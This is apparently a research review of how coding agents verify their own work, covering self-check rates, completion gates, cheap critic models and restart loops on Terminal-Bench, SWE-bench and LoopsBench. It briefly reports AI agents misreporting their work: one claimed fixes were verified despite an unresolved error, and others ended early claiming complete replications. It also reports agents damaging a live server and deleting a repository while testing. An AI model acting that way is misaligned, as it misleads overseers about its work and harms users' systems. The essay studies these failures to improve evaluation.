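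Three language models then read each log and marked the tool call that first produced a solution complete enough to grade. Luo and colleagues replayed the recorded commands up to that call in a fresh environment and ran the official grader on the result. The agent never saw this grade. The models also labelled the agent's first round of checking after that call by whether it exposed an error, found none, or gave no usable result. Comparing the label with the grade shows whether the agent's check was right.

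In one of the runs, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that addition is commutative. The grader would have rejected its first full proof. The agent then compiled the file, got an error, corrected the faulty step and compiled again without errors. Its own check therefore led it from a wrong solution to a correct one.

On average, 31.9% of first solutions were right. Agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. Their checks exposed 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and 49.4% of these exposed errors ended in a correct final state. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were right.

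That last figure depends as much on the quality of the first drafts as on the checks. Of 100 first solutions, about 32 are right, and 29 of these pass. About 68 are wrong, and 26 of these also pass, so only about 29 of the 55 that pass are right. If the drafts were better, a pass from the same checks would be more reliable. GPT-5.5's checks caught only 49.6% of its errors, compared with 69.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, yet 64.2% of the solutions that passed GPT-5.5's checks were right, compared with only 29.8% for the smaller model.

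The definitions of a check and a pass are generous to the agents. Any active attempt to get outside evidence counts as a check, including listing a directory to confirm a file exists, and a successful check of one narrow property counts as a pass. An error counts as exposed if it is visible in the output, even if the agent at first fails to notice it, so agents may never have noticed some of the errors they left unrepaired. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 logs that people had reviewed, the three judges agreed with the corrected labels between 77% and 87% of the time, and Luo and colleagues settled most disagreements by majority vote.

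Stronger models found a smaller share of their own errors but repaired far more of the ones they found. GPT-5.5 repaired 75.5% of the errors it found, compared with 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Weaker models' errors are probably easier to find because they often cause obvious failures, such as a crash or a missing file, while a strong model's remaining errors are subtle enough to pass a quick test. If so, strong agents need a loop that adds better checks, and weak agents need one that helps with repairs.

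### Comparing the formula with the observed rise

By the end of the run, 57.3% of attempts were correct, 25.4 points more than at the first complete solution. If one round of checking and repair produced this rise, the catch-and-fix formula should account for it. With p = 0.319, c = 0.614 and r = 0.494, repairs add (1 − p)cr, or 20.6 points. At most 9.8% of correct solutions raised a false alarm, so ruining all of these would subtract only 3.1 points. The formula therefore predicts a rise of between 17.5 and 20.6 points, which is less than the observed 25.4.

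Multiplying the averages makes the predicted rise slightly too high, because the models that exposed the most errors repaired the fewest. The next table applies the formula to each model separately and ignores breakage, so each expected rise is an upper limit on what the first round of checking can explain.

| Model | First solution right | Errors exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Expected rise | Observed rise |
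|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 14.5 points | 14.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 23.7 points | 24.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 20.9 points | 28.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 19.0 points | 29.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 19.7 points | 36.5 points |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 18.5 points | 25.4 points |

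The formula's prediction is almost exact for the smallest model but far too low for the strongest ones. The main reason is that the judges labelled only the first round of checking. If that round found nothing but the agent later ran a broader test and fixed a fault, the repair counts towards the final grade but not the catch rate. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap is so wide that about half of the errors missed in the first round must have disappeared later. Agents that keep working and try different checks do find some of the errors they first missed, which is evidence against the formula's most pessimistic assumption, that an error missed once is never found.

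Mislabelled checks would also contribute to the gap if the judges recorded checks that exposed an error as having missed it. Another contributor may be that the first complete solution was sometimes a draft the agent already considered preliminary, since the judges were told not to skip such drafts. The agent would have improved such a draft anyway as part of its ordinary work.

About 4% of runs never produced a complete solution. These runs count as failures in the final accuracy figure but are left out of the starting one, so the true rise is probably a little larger than 25.4 points.

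### Why the rise is not the effect of a loop

The 25.4-point rise starts at the first draft that could be graded, well before the completion claim that would trigger a loop. Most of what follows that draft is the normal cycle of running a program and fixing it. GLM-5.2, for example, compiled its proof and found the error before claiming to be finished. A loop therefore has to improve on the final 57.3%, which already includes the gains from the agent's own checking.

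If the average rates stayed the same for one more round, repairs would add up to another 13 points. That is surely too optimistic, because the remaining errors survived the earlier rounds. In roughly half of the final failures, the first check had exposed an error, but the agent failed to fix it or replaced it with another. Prompting the agent to look again doesn't give it the skill it lacked in those cases.

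The agents in these runs also weren't entirely without a re-check loop. In an appendix on the harness's influence, Luo and colleagues argue that the near-universal checking comes from the models themselves, because the basic prompt of Terminus-2 never tells them to verify a solution or run tests. But *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that Terminus-2 requires the agent to mark the task as complete in two consecutive turns before the run ends, to guard against stopping too early. The harness responds to the first claim with a general question and accepts the second. This is the mildest form of re-check loop, in which the agent judges its own work once and keeps its context.

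The confirmation question could have raised the checking rate slightly if some agents tested their work only after receiving it. Under the labelling instructions, the question itself doesn't count as a check, but a test the agent ran in response would. The question could also account for part of the 25.4 points, but how much is unknown because Luo and colleagues don't separate what happened before the first claim from what happened after it. Terminus-2 is the standard harness for comparing models on Terminal-Bench, so scores obtained with it already include any effect of the question.

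One recorded failure suggests that the harness's general question sometimes contributes nothing. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines runs of GPT-6 Sol in the unmodified Terminus-2 harness. In one run, the agent had to repair a web service that schedules jobs. Early on, it tried the time "24:00" and got an "invalid date" error. Several turns later, it reported that the fixes were in place and verified, listing other tests that had passed. The harness replied with its general question and an idle terminal prompt, neither of which mentioned the earlier error. The agent did not change its claim, and the run failed. In a successful run of the same task, the agent had planned to convert "24:00" and test it again. The paper points out that the harness had no record linking a failed test to a later one, so it would have needed new machinery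 to ask a better question.

### Reading the correlation between repair and success

Across the ten models, repair rate and final accuracy have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how much recovery matters to overall performance. But part of the correlation comes from how repair is measured. A repair counts as successful only if the final state passes the grader, so every successful repair is also a final success.

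General ability could explain the rest. In the same per-model results, the accuracy of the first solution, before the agent has checked or repaired anything, also has a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. The share of errors exposed has a correlation of about −0.92 with final accuracy, likely because strong models leave fewer obvious errors to find. A comparison across ten models of such different strength can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of checking.

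### Teaching a model to check

Training experiments offer better evidence that checking affects the outcome, because they change the behaviour and then measure the result. Luo and colleagues let three Qwen3.5 models work until they had a complete solution, then handed the session to a stronger model, GLM-5.2, with detailed instructions to test and repair the solution. They kept the sessions that ended in a correct state, removed the instructions, and trained each Qwen model on GLM-5.2's part of those sessions. They call the method Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD).

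Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 9.7, 16.9 and 11.6 points. Some of that gain would come from any training on a stronger model's work. Training on runs in which GLM-5.2 did the same tasks from start to finish produced gains that were 4.5 to 8.6 points smaller. The difference suggests that models benefit from seeing repairs of the kinds of mistakes they make themselves.

Part of the gain came from better first solutions rather than from checking. Averaged over the three models, first solutions were right 5.5 points more often, and the net improvement after the first solution grew by 7.2 points, from 19.7 to 27.0. The trained models turned a right solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of runs. They also used fewer turns on tasks that all versions could solve, and slightly to moderately fewer tokens in total. Better checking therefore didn't require longer runs, whereas an added loop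 uses extra turns for its extra checks.

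## A controlled comparison of 17 ways to make agents check their work

Unlike recorded runs, an experiment can isolate the effect of a loop if it changes only the loop and not the model, tasks or tools. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran seven coding models this way, first in a plain harness and then with each of 17 added forms of checking. Eight of the 17 are completion gates, so the experiment directly tests what happens when a harness tells an agent to re-check its finished work.

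The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to fix real bugs reported in open-source projects so that the project's tests pass. Zhang and colleagues used about 30 tasks from each and ran every model three times per task under every design. The seven models were Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5, with none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the plain harness, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench attempts and 70.9% of the SWE-bench attempts.

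The designs intervene at four points. Two tell the agent at the start to run its finished work the way a user would and fix what is wrong. Three send reminders during the work, either after edits or every third turn, up to four times. The eight gates act when the agent tries to finish. In the other four, a separate model examines the work before the harness accepts it.

### The eight completion gates

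A gate fires when the agent takes a turn without calling a tool. It sends the agent one message, then lets it stop on its next attempt, whatever state the files are in. Each gate is therefore a re-check loop with one extra pass, in which the agent judges its own work and keeps its context.

The gates use three kinds of message. "Inspect changes" asks the agent to re-read its edits, look for mistakes and missed requirements, and finish if it finds none. "Run and check" and "recheck before finishing" ask it to run the work through the command or page a user would use and read the real output. They add that re-reading the code is not evidence. "Reject completion" tells the agent that an automated verification pass has found the task incomplete and that it must keep working. No such pass has taken place, so the agent gets this message even when its work is correct.

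Zhang and colleagues also varied the sender label on the gate messages, which tells a chat model who a message is from. The harness sent some as the system (the label for the developer's standing instructions), some as the user, and some as the user with a marker identifying them as automated. If the agent is still working after 80% of the task's time limit, two of the gates send their message then instead of waiting for it to stop.

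The table gives the average change in success, in percentage points, and the range across the seven models.

| Gate | Terminal-Bench | Range | SWE-bench | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect changes, automated | +0.7 | −8.3 to +10.7 | +0.5 | −9.2 to +9.2 |
| Run and check, automated | +2.6 | −10.7 to +12.0 | −0.5 | −5.7 to +4.6 |
| Run and check, system | +4.5 | −2.4 to +10.7 | +1.5 | −6.9 to +8.0 |
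| Recheck, user | +4.1 | −4.8 to +15.5 | −0.3 | −6.9 to +9.2 |
| Recheck, user, early | +4.8 | −7.1 to +13.3 | +4.1 | −4.6 to +10.3 |
| Reject, automated | +4.0 | −2.4 to +10.7 | +5.3 | −2.3 to +12.6 |
| Reject, user | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.5 | +4.1 | 0.0 to +13.8 |
| Reject, user, early | +6.0 | 0.0 to +17.9 | +6.2 | +1.1 to +11.5 |

The automated request to run and check the work raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Early rejection is the only gate that lowered no model's score on either benchmark. With this few tasks, chance alone can produce differences of this size, so the results don't establish that re-checking helps some models and hurts others.

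### How much of this could be chance

An agent given the same task twice often takes a different route and gets a different result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running each of their agent configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. They calculate that reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about nine full runs per agent.

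Zhang and colleagues' accuracy tables have no margins of error, but the task counts allow a rough estimate. On SWE-bench, the reported changes are multiples of 1/87, which points to 29 tasks with three trials each. If those tasks vary about as much as the full set, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) works out as follows:

```
one run on 29 tasks          1.5 × √(500/29)  ≈ 6.2 points
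average of three trials      6.2 / √3         ≈ 3.6
gain over the baseline       3.6 × √2         ≈ 5.1
average gain, seven models   5.1 / √7         ≈ 1.9
```

The third line is larger than the second because the baseline score has its own error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that can be used for Terminal-Bench. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, the variance of a single attempt averages 1/6. Zhang and colleagues report using 31 Terminal-Bench tasks, but the changes for most models are multiples of 1/84, which suggests 28 tasks with three trials each. The standard error is then about 6.3 points for one model's gain and 2.4 for the average gain of seven models.

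The 95% margin of error for a single model, about twice the standard error, is roughly 12 points on Terminal-Bench and 10 on SWE-bench. None of the losses in the table is that large. The spread between models is also about what chance would produce. For any one gate, the seven Terminal-Bench results typically have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the same as the estimated standard error of each result. So the experiment gives little reason to think that a gate suits one of these models better than another.

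Similar results across designs don't prove that an effect is real, because every design for a given model is compared with the same baseline. Kimi scored lower on Terminal-Bench with six of the eight gates, but if its baseline runs were lucky, every gate would look harmful. MiniMax scored higher on SWE-bench with all 17 designs, including those that only add an instruction at the start, and this could similarly come from an unlucky baseline. The average baseline on Terminal-Bench has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and an error there shifts all 17 average gains in the same direction.

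Comparisons between gates avoid this problem because the baseline cancels out. On Terminal-Bench, the eight average gains have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which again is what chance would produce if all eight gates were equally good. In that case, the best of the eight would typically show a gain of about 6 points, as early rejection does. On SWE-bench, the gains vary almost twice as much as they would by chance, so some differences are probably real. The three rejection gates gained 4.1 to 6.2 points there, while the four requests to inspect or test at the end gained between −0.5 and +1.5.

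These margins cover only random variation between repeated runs, not variation from which tasks were in the set. Running more models doesn't reduce the variation from task choice, because all seven attempted the same tasks. Hardware can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only the memory and processor limits moved a Claude model's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by up to 6 points. Zhang and colleagues ran every trial in the same kind of cloud sandbox, which should remove most of that effect from comparisons between designs.

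The choice of tasks could also inflate the gains. For Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues first ran four of the seven models on all 89 tasks, then picked a balance of tasks that the agents usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. For SWE-bench, they chose 30 tasks by how long a human needs to fix the bug, ran the baseline, and adjusted the set to include both reliably solved tasks and tasks with room for improvement. If they reused those baseline runs in the final comparison, the baseline had done badly on some of the tasks with room for improvement by chance, and any second attempt would have gone better. This would inflate every design's gain on SWE-bench without favoring any one design.

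The selected tasks also give a re-check more errors to fix than it would find in everyday use of a top agent. The baseline here was 55%, while the best agents on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard scored about 83% on the full Terminal-Bench 2.1 by mid-2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. An agent that remembers the published fix doesn't benefit from a re-check, so gains on new bugs could differ.

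### What agents did after the message

The agents reacted much more strongly to a rejection than to a request. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues measured the median number of steps each model took after the gate.

| Message | Runs that reached the gate | Further steps (median) | Runs with file changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect changes, automated | 65–89% | 4–6 | 38–66% |
| Recheck, user | 50–93% | 4–8 | 57–95% |
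| Reject, user | 52–90% | 12–19 | 86–96% |

The ranges again cover the seven models, and the last column counts only runs in which the gate fired. Nearly every agent changed something after a rejection, even though much of the work must have been right already. The SWE-bench score still rose by 4 to 6 points. With the fix and breakage rates assumed in the earlier examples (0.5 and 0.3), a gate that rejects everything would have lowered it by almost 7 points.

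The breakage rate must therefore have been much lower than 0.3. If the agents repaired half of their wrong SWE-bench solutions after a rejection, they could have broken only 12% to 15% of the right ones. If they repaired a quarter, which seems more realistic, they broke only 2% to 5%. Many of the file changes may have been new tests or edits that didn't affect the result. The agents were evidently better at keeping a right answer when challenged than GPT-4 was in the 2023 mathematics tests, probably because they could run the code to check that it still worked.

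Many runs never reached a gate because they ran out of time before claiming to be finished. Only about half of Kimi's runs reached the user recheck or the user rejection. The early trigger reaches some of these runs and leaves time for repairs. It did better than the ordinary trigger in all four available comparisons (two messages on each of two benchmarks), by 2.8 points on average with a standard error of about 1.1. For DeepSeek V4-Pro on Terminal-Bench, where 57% of runs reached the ordinary rejection gate, the gain was 3.6 points with the ordinary trigger and 17.9 points with the early one.

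This makes the best result in the experiment harder to interpret. An agent that is told the task is incomplete while it is still working hasn't yet claimed to be finished, and the message may well be true. Some of the benefit of early rejection could come from a nudge late in a long run, which is closer to a reminder than to a re-check of finished work. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the files weren't graded when the message was sent. Grading them then would also have shown how many repairs and regressions went into each average, which can't be worked out by comparing separate runs.

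### A repair and a ruined server

Zhang and colleagues publish ten pairs of logs from Terminal-Bench, some chosen because the added check succeeded and others because it failed. The pairs illustrate how a re-check can succeed or fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often each happens.

In the task regex-log, the agent writes a regular expression (a search pattern) to find dates in log lines that contain an internet address. MiniMax wrote a pattern that only worked if the date came after the address. All its tests put the date last, so they passed. In the baseline run, it stopped there and failed. In the run with early rejection, the agent was told only that the task was incomplete, not what was wrong. It wrote 26 more tests, which also passed. Then it tried a line with the date first, got no match, noticed that the task had never specified an order, and rewrote the pattern. More effort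 was enough because wider testing could expose the mistake and the agent eventually varied the order.

In git-multibranch, the agent sets up a server that publishes a web page from each of two branches of a repository. Kimi reported that it had checked the whole workflow. The gate prompted it to run the work as people would really use it, so Kimi wrote an end-to-end test. During repeated testing, it pushed extra words to both published pages and left them there. Its final report described the main page as containing the expected text followed by the word "unique". The run failed because the grader accepted only the expected text. In the baseline run, Kimi also tested the server but restored both pages before finishing.

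The setup may well have been right before the gate reopened it, but nobody graded it at that point. Qwen3.7-Max made a related mistake on the same task after being told at the start to run its work. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, lost the script that published the pages, and failed even after rebuilding it. Any request for realistic testing carries this risk when the work is a live system and the agent tests directly on it. A gate's message could ask the agent to test on a copy or to restore the original state afterwards, but none did.

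### Instructions and reminders without a gate

A harness can make the agent check more without waiting for it to claim completion. The next table compares the gates with the cheaper alternatives and with the critic, with costs relative to a baseline of 1.00. Zhang and colleagues give numerical costs for the rejection gates and early rechecking, but show the other gates' costs only in charts.

| Approach | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench gain | Cost |
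|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during work (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Early recheck (1) | +4.8 | 1.13 | +4.1 | 1.20 |
| Rejection gates (3) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

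On Terminal-Bench, the eight gates gained an average of 3.6 points, and the five designs with only instructions or reminders gained 3.4. So for most kinds of message, waiting until the agent claims to be finished seems to have no particular advantage on that benchmark. On SWE-bench, the gates gained an average of 2.6 points and the other five designs gained 1.8. The gates' small lead there comes from the rejections and the early recheck.

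Reminders made the agents check their work much more often. In baseline runs on Terminal-Bench, only 6% to 14% of editing turns were followed by a recognised check in a later turn before the next edit. After a user-role reminder, the agents ran such a check within two turns in 58% to 72% of cases. The two measures cover different stretches of time, though the increase is clearly large. But the average gain in task success from that reminder was 5.4 points on one benchmark and −0.3 on the other. With reminders, the agents also used 14% to 25% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench.

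A reminder can't help when the agent checks the wrong thing. In query-optimize, DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a slow database query. After four reminders, it confirmed that its version returned identical output in 0.76 seconds instead of four minutes, and stopped. The grader allowed the query to take at most 5% longer than a reference solution, which set a limit of about 0.64 seconds, and the agent's query took 0.82. In the baseline run, the same model kept comparing alternatives until it reached 0.47 seconds, and passed. As with the timer test that never let a session expire, the agent's checks were accurate but didn't cover the requirement that decided the result.

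### The separate critic

In the four remaining designs, Qwen3.7-Plus, a low-cost model, acts as the critic for all seven agents and starts with a fresh context. It can open the files and run commands in the agent's sandbox, but it is told not to change the work and has to keep its own tests in a temporary folder. If the critic approves, the run ends, so unlike a rejection gate, it can leave correct work alone. If it objects, the harness sends its findings to the agent and accepts the next version without another review.

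Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of the critic. Two receive the task and the agent's changes, and two also receive the full log of the agent's session. In each pair, one critic derives its checklist from the task alone, and the other also tries to disprove every claim the agent makes. The version with the full log and a checklist from the task alone gained the most of the four on Terminal-Bench (9.5 points) and the least on SWE-bench (3.9), so neither adding the log nor trying to disprove the agent's claims is reliably better. The full log makes the critic 29% to 43% more expensive, and they recommend leaving it out.

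On regex-log, the critic found the same fault in MiniMax's pattern that the agent had found after an early rejection. The critic tested a line with the date before the address and reported the failure. This time the agent received a failing example instead of a bare claim that something was wrong, and it fixed the pattern. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python. Its own tests passed, but the critic tried a purchase that took an account below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL format has no room for, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault and repaired it. Correct findings don't always lead to a repair, though. A critic confirmed that GLM-5.2's program failed to clean up after cancelled jobs, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent had fixed it.

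The average cost of 1.00 on SWE-bench understates what a critic adds. A critic runs only after the agent has finished, so it can't make the earlier work cheaper, and its own work always costs something. The agents therefore happened to spend slightly less than in the baseline runs. The figure also depends on the prices used. Qwen3.7-Max costs six times as much as the critic per uncached input token and 4.5 times as much per output token, while DeepSeek V4-Flash is cheaper than the critic. A developer who used the same expensive model as both agent and critic would pay more.

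### More rounds and more critics

On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues also extended one critic design in two ways. In the first, the critic reviews the work again after each revision and can see its previous checklist. In the second, several critics review the same version separately, and if any of them objects, the work goes back once for revision.

| Setting | Success | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
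| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

All the larger settings scored higher than the single review, but they were all compared with the same single-review result of 62.7%. That result may be a little low by chance, since another critic design reached 64.6% with one round. The largest gain was 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

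Most of the gain from repetition came in the second round, which fits the earlier arithmetic of repeated re-checks. Running four critics cost about as much as running four rounds, roughly $0.14 per trial. The critics saved money on revision because the agent received all the findings together and revised once, instead of starting again after each review.

### Visual work judged by people

Tests can't easily grade a game or an animation, so Zhang and colleagues built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as a playable brick-breaking game, a simulated cloth and a sales dashboard. Raters from a company data team tried two versions of the same product by the same model, one from the plain harness and one with added checking, without knowing which was which. They chose the better one or declared a tie. The net preference is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

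The starting instruction and the reminder each scored −3.2, and the early recheck scored +2.7. The critic's four versions scored higher, between +13.2 and +23.8, but much of that comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max. Raters preferred its reviewed version by 71 to 92 points, far above any other result. Without that model, the critic that sees only the changes averages +11.0 instead of +21.2, and the critic that sees the full log averages +3.6 instead of +13.2. The averages for the versions that must also look at the rendered product fall too, from +23.8 to +12.7 and from +21.6 to +9.8.

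An effect that large in only one model suggests that its unreviewed products had a recurring fault, which the critic happened to catch. The other six models provide weaker but still favourable evidence, since all six improved with both critics that saw only the changes. However, each model contributed at most 36 pairs of products, and the standard error for a single model could be as high as 17 points. Early rechecking was the only gate in this comparison, so the raters never judged the products of a rejection gate.

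### Testing the advice to avoid self-checking

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid completion-time self-checking and use a cheap critic instead. The Terminal-Bench results support this. The four critics gained 7.7 points on average, and the three rejection gates gained 4.0. The standard error of that 3.7-point difference is about 1.3 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it, although the size of the gap could change with a different set of tasks.

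On SWE-bench, the best critic was not clearly better than the best rejection gate, early rejection. The critic gained 6.6 points and early rejection 6.2, a gap of 0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.9. The critic did better with four models and the gate with three. Across all designs, critics gained an average of 5.4 points and rejection gates 5.2. The critics' average depends heavily on Kimi, which gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points depending on the critic. Without Kimi, the four critics average between 1.9 and 4.8 points, and early rejection averages 6.7. Excluding a model after seeing the results is not a valid way to choose the better method, but it shows how easily the order could change.

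The case against rejection gates on SWE-bench is therefore that they cost about 1.5 times as much as the baseline, for a gain that a critic achieved at almost no extra cost. The case against early rechecking is weaker, because it gained 4.8 and 4.1 points at 1.13 and 1.20 times the baseline cost. It is a reasonable choice for someone who has no second model or doesn't want to send the code to one. This advice is based on one harness and one critic model. In a different harness, *Vestrum* (2026) reports no gain from either stop gates or a separate reviewer.

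It also isn't clear why the critic did better on Terminal-Bench. Unlike the gates, it uses a different model, starts with a fresh context, can approve the work, and has far more detailed instructions. It has to list every requirement by importance, work out the expected answer independently, and ask where work that looks finished could still be wrong. None of the gates gave the agent instructions like these. If the instructions were the main cause, a longer gate message might achieve much of the same gain without a critic. None of the 17 designs spent the extra money on a second attempt from scratch, which is the most important alternative to compare with a rejection gate that costs 1.5 to 1.8 times the baseline.

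The advice probably matters most for strong agents. Suppose an agent repairs a quarter of its wrong work after a rejection and breaks 3% of its right work, rates that fit the SWE-bench results. Rejecting every completion claim would then raise a 70.9% success rate by about 5 points but lower a 95% success rate by 1.6 points.

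## Experiments with continuation and fresh restarts

A completion gate mostly has to deal with mistakes on short tasks, but on long tasks the agent may also stop with whole parts of the work undone. The loop then only has to send it back to do the rest. If stopping early is the main failure on long tasks, sending the agent back should help more there than it did on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench.

Sending an agent back to its work can improve task success for three reasons. The agent may get further because it has more budget, it may work better because a fresh session clears its context, or it may find and fix errors in its earlier work. Only the third is re-checking in the strict sense, and most of the experiments change at least two of these factors at once.

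### A loop around 112 long coding tasks

*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and several universities, is the largest experiment. It tested 25 combinations of model and coding harness with and without an outer loop that starts the agent again. The 112 tasks comprise 57 university programming projects, 29 sequences of changes to open-source software, and 26 tasks that follow a line of research papers through successive methods. Each task consists of units with their own tests, and many units depend on earlier ones. One task, based on nine merged changes that took the original developers 4.2 months, has 12 units, and its longest chain of dependencies is six units long. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes at the end, so one missing unit fails the task.

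The first prompt already tells the agent to read every requirement, keep going until it has implemented them all, and report in its final summary how many it reviewed, implemented and found blocked. The version without the loop therefore has the full requirements from the start, as a fair test needs. The agent also has to commit each finished unit separately and save the changes as a patch file, so a later session can see from the files which units an earlier one recorded as done.

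When a session ends, the outer loop starts a new one in the same workspace, with a default of three sessions. This is close to a Ralph loop with a cap. According to the paper, each restart comes with "a freshly derived residual", meaning the work that remains. Li and colleagues print the first prompt but not the later ones, and they don't explain how the harness works out what remains. If it lists units with no patch file, the agent learns only which work is unfinished. If it used the results of the grading tests, the agent would learn which finished units were wrong. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent can't see those results, so a list of unfinished units seems more likely.

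| Model and harness | Resolved without the loop | With the loop | Extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 17.0% | 25.0% | 9 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 14.3% | 21.4% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 13.4% | 20.5% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | 11.6% | 18.8% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 4.5% | 7.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 4.5% | 7.1% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen Code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

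None of the 25 combinations did worse with the loop, and 24 did better. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which resolved nothing either way.

Gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues ran twelve of the combinations three times with the loop and counted the tasks resolved in at least one run. For Opus 4.7 the count rose only from 28 to 30, and no combination gained more than two tasks. If chance could produce nine extra tasks, it should also have produced larger differences between complete runs.

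In percentage points, these gains are larger than those of most gates on shorter tasks, but a far larger share of the tasks had also failed to begin with. The loop completed 9 of the 93 tasks that Opus 4.7 had failed, or about 10%. The three rejection gates, on average, fixed about 9% of the failures on Terminal-Bench and 18% on SWE-bench. By this measure, sending an agent back helped more on SWE-bench's shorter tasks than on long ones. The comparison is rough because the models differ and because LoopsBench gives no credit for a task that is nearly complete. Opus 4.7's share of passing tests rose from 41.2% to 53.1%, so the loop also advanced many tasks that it didn't finish.

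It isn't clear that the gain came from the longest tasks. Before continuation, Opus 4.7 resolved 14 of the 57 university projects but only one of the 29 sequences of software changes, which include the largest tasks in the set (one has 817 units). Li and colleagues don't break down the results with the loop in this way. Since university projects account for most of the tasks resolved without the loop, they may also account for most of the extra tasks resolved with it.

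### How much of the gain is extra budget

With the loop, Opus 4.7 used an average of 6.9 million tokens per task, and GPT-5.5 in Codex used 8.4 million. Li and colleagues report no token counts for the runs without it, so readers can't calculate how many extra tokens the loop used. If the later sessions were as long as the first, the loop would triple token use.

The same money could pay for three independent attempts at the task instead. The experiment with repeated runs doesn't test this, because each of those runs already included the loop. If three single sessions also resolved only two more tasks than one, Opus 4.7 would reach 21 tasks, compared with 28 for the loop, and the developer would still need a reliable way to pick the right attempt. Continuation probably has an advantage on tasks with many parts. An agent that has correctly finished eight of twelve units only needs to do the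 other four, while a new attempt has to get all twelve right. The earlier calculation that favoured discarding flagged work gave no value to partial progress, because it treated each result as either right or wrong.

Using more tokens does not ensure a better result. When both harnesses ran GPT-5.4 with the loop, the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent used 8.9 million tokens per task and resolved 7.1% of tasks, while Codex used 7.9 million and resolved 18.8%.

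An older experiment, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), looked more directly at agents that stop too soon. It gave agents up to 12 hours to reproduce each of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A model then graded the results against detailed criteria that the original papers' authors had helped write. In the ordinary harness, the agent could end the run at any time. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that it had replicated the whole paper or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve.

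Starace and colleagues then built IterativeAgent, a version of the agent that cannot end its own run and is told to work in small steps. They tested it with three models.

| Model | Score when it could stop | Score when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The two models that tended to stop early improved, while the third, which did not, got worse. This is consistent with the benefit coming from preventing early stops, but the prompts changed at the same time and could also explain the results. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed its ability to stop without changing the prompts.

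Most of the extra hours seem to have added little. When o1 had 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Snapshots from four of the papers show its score mostly levelling off after the first hour. A full 12-hour run cost about $400 per paper in model fees, so a developer could probably have got most of the improvement for much less.

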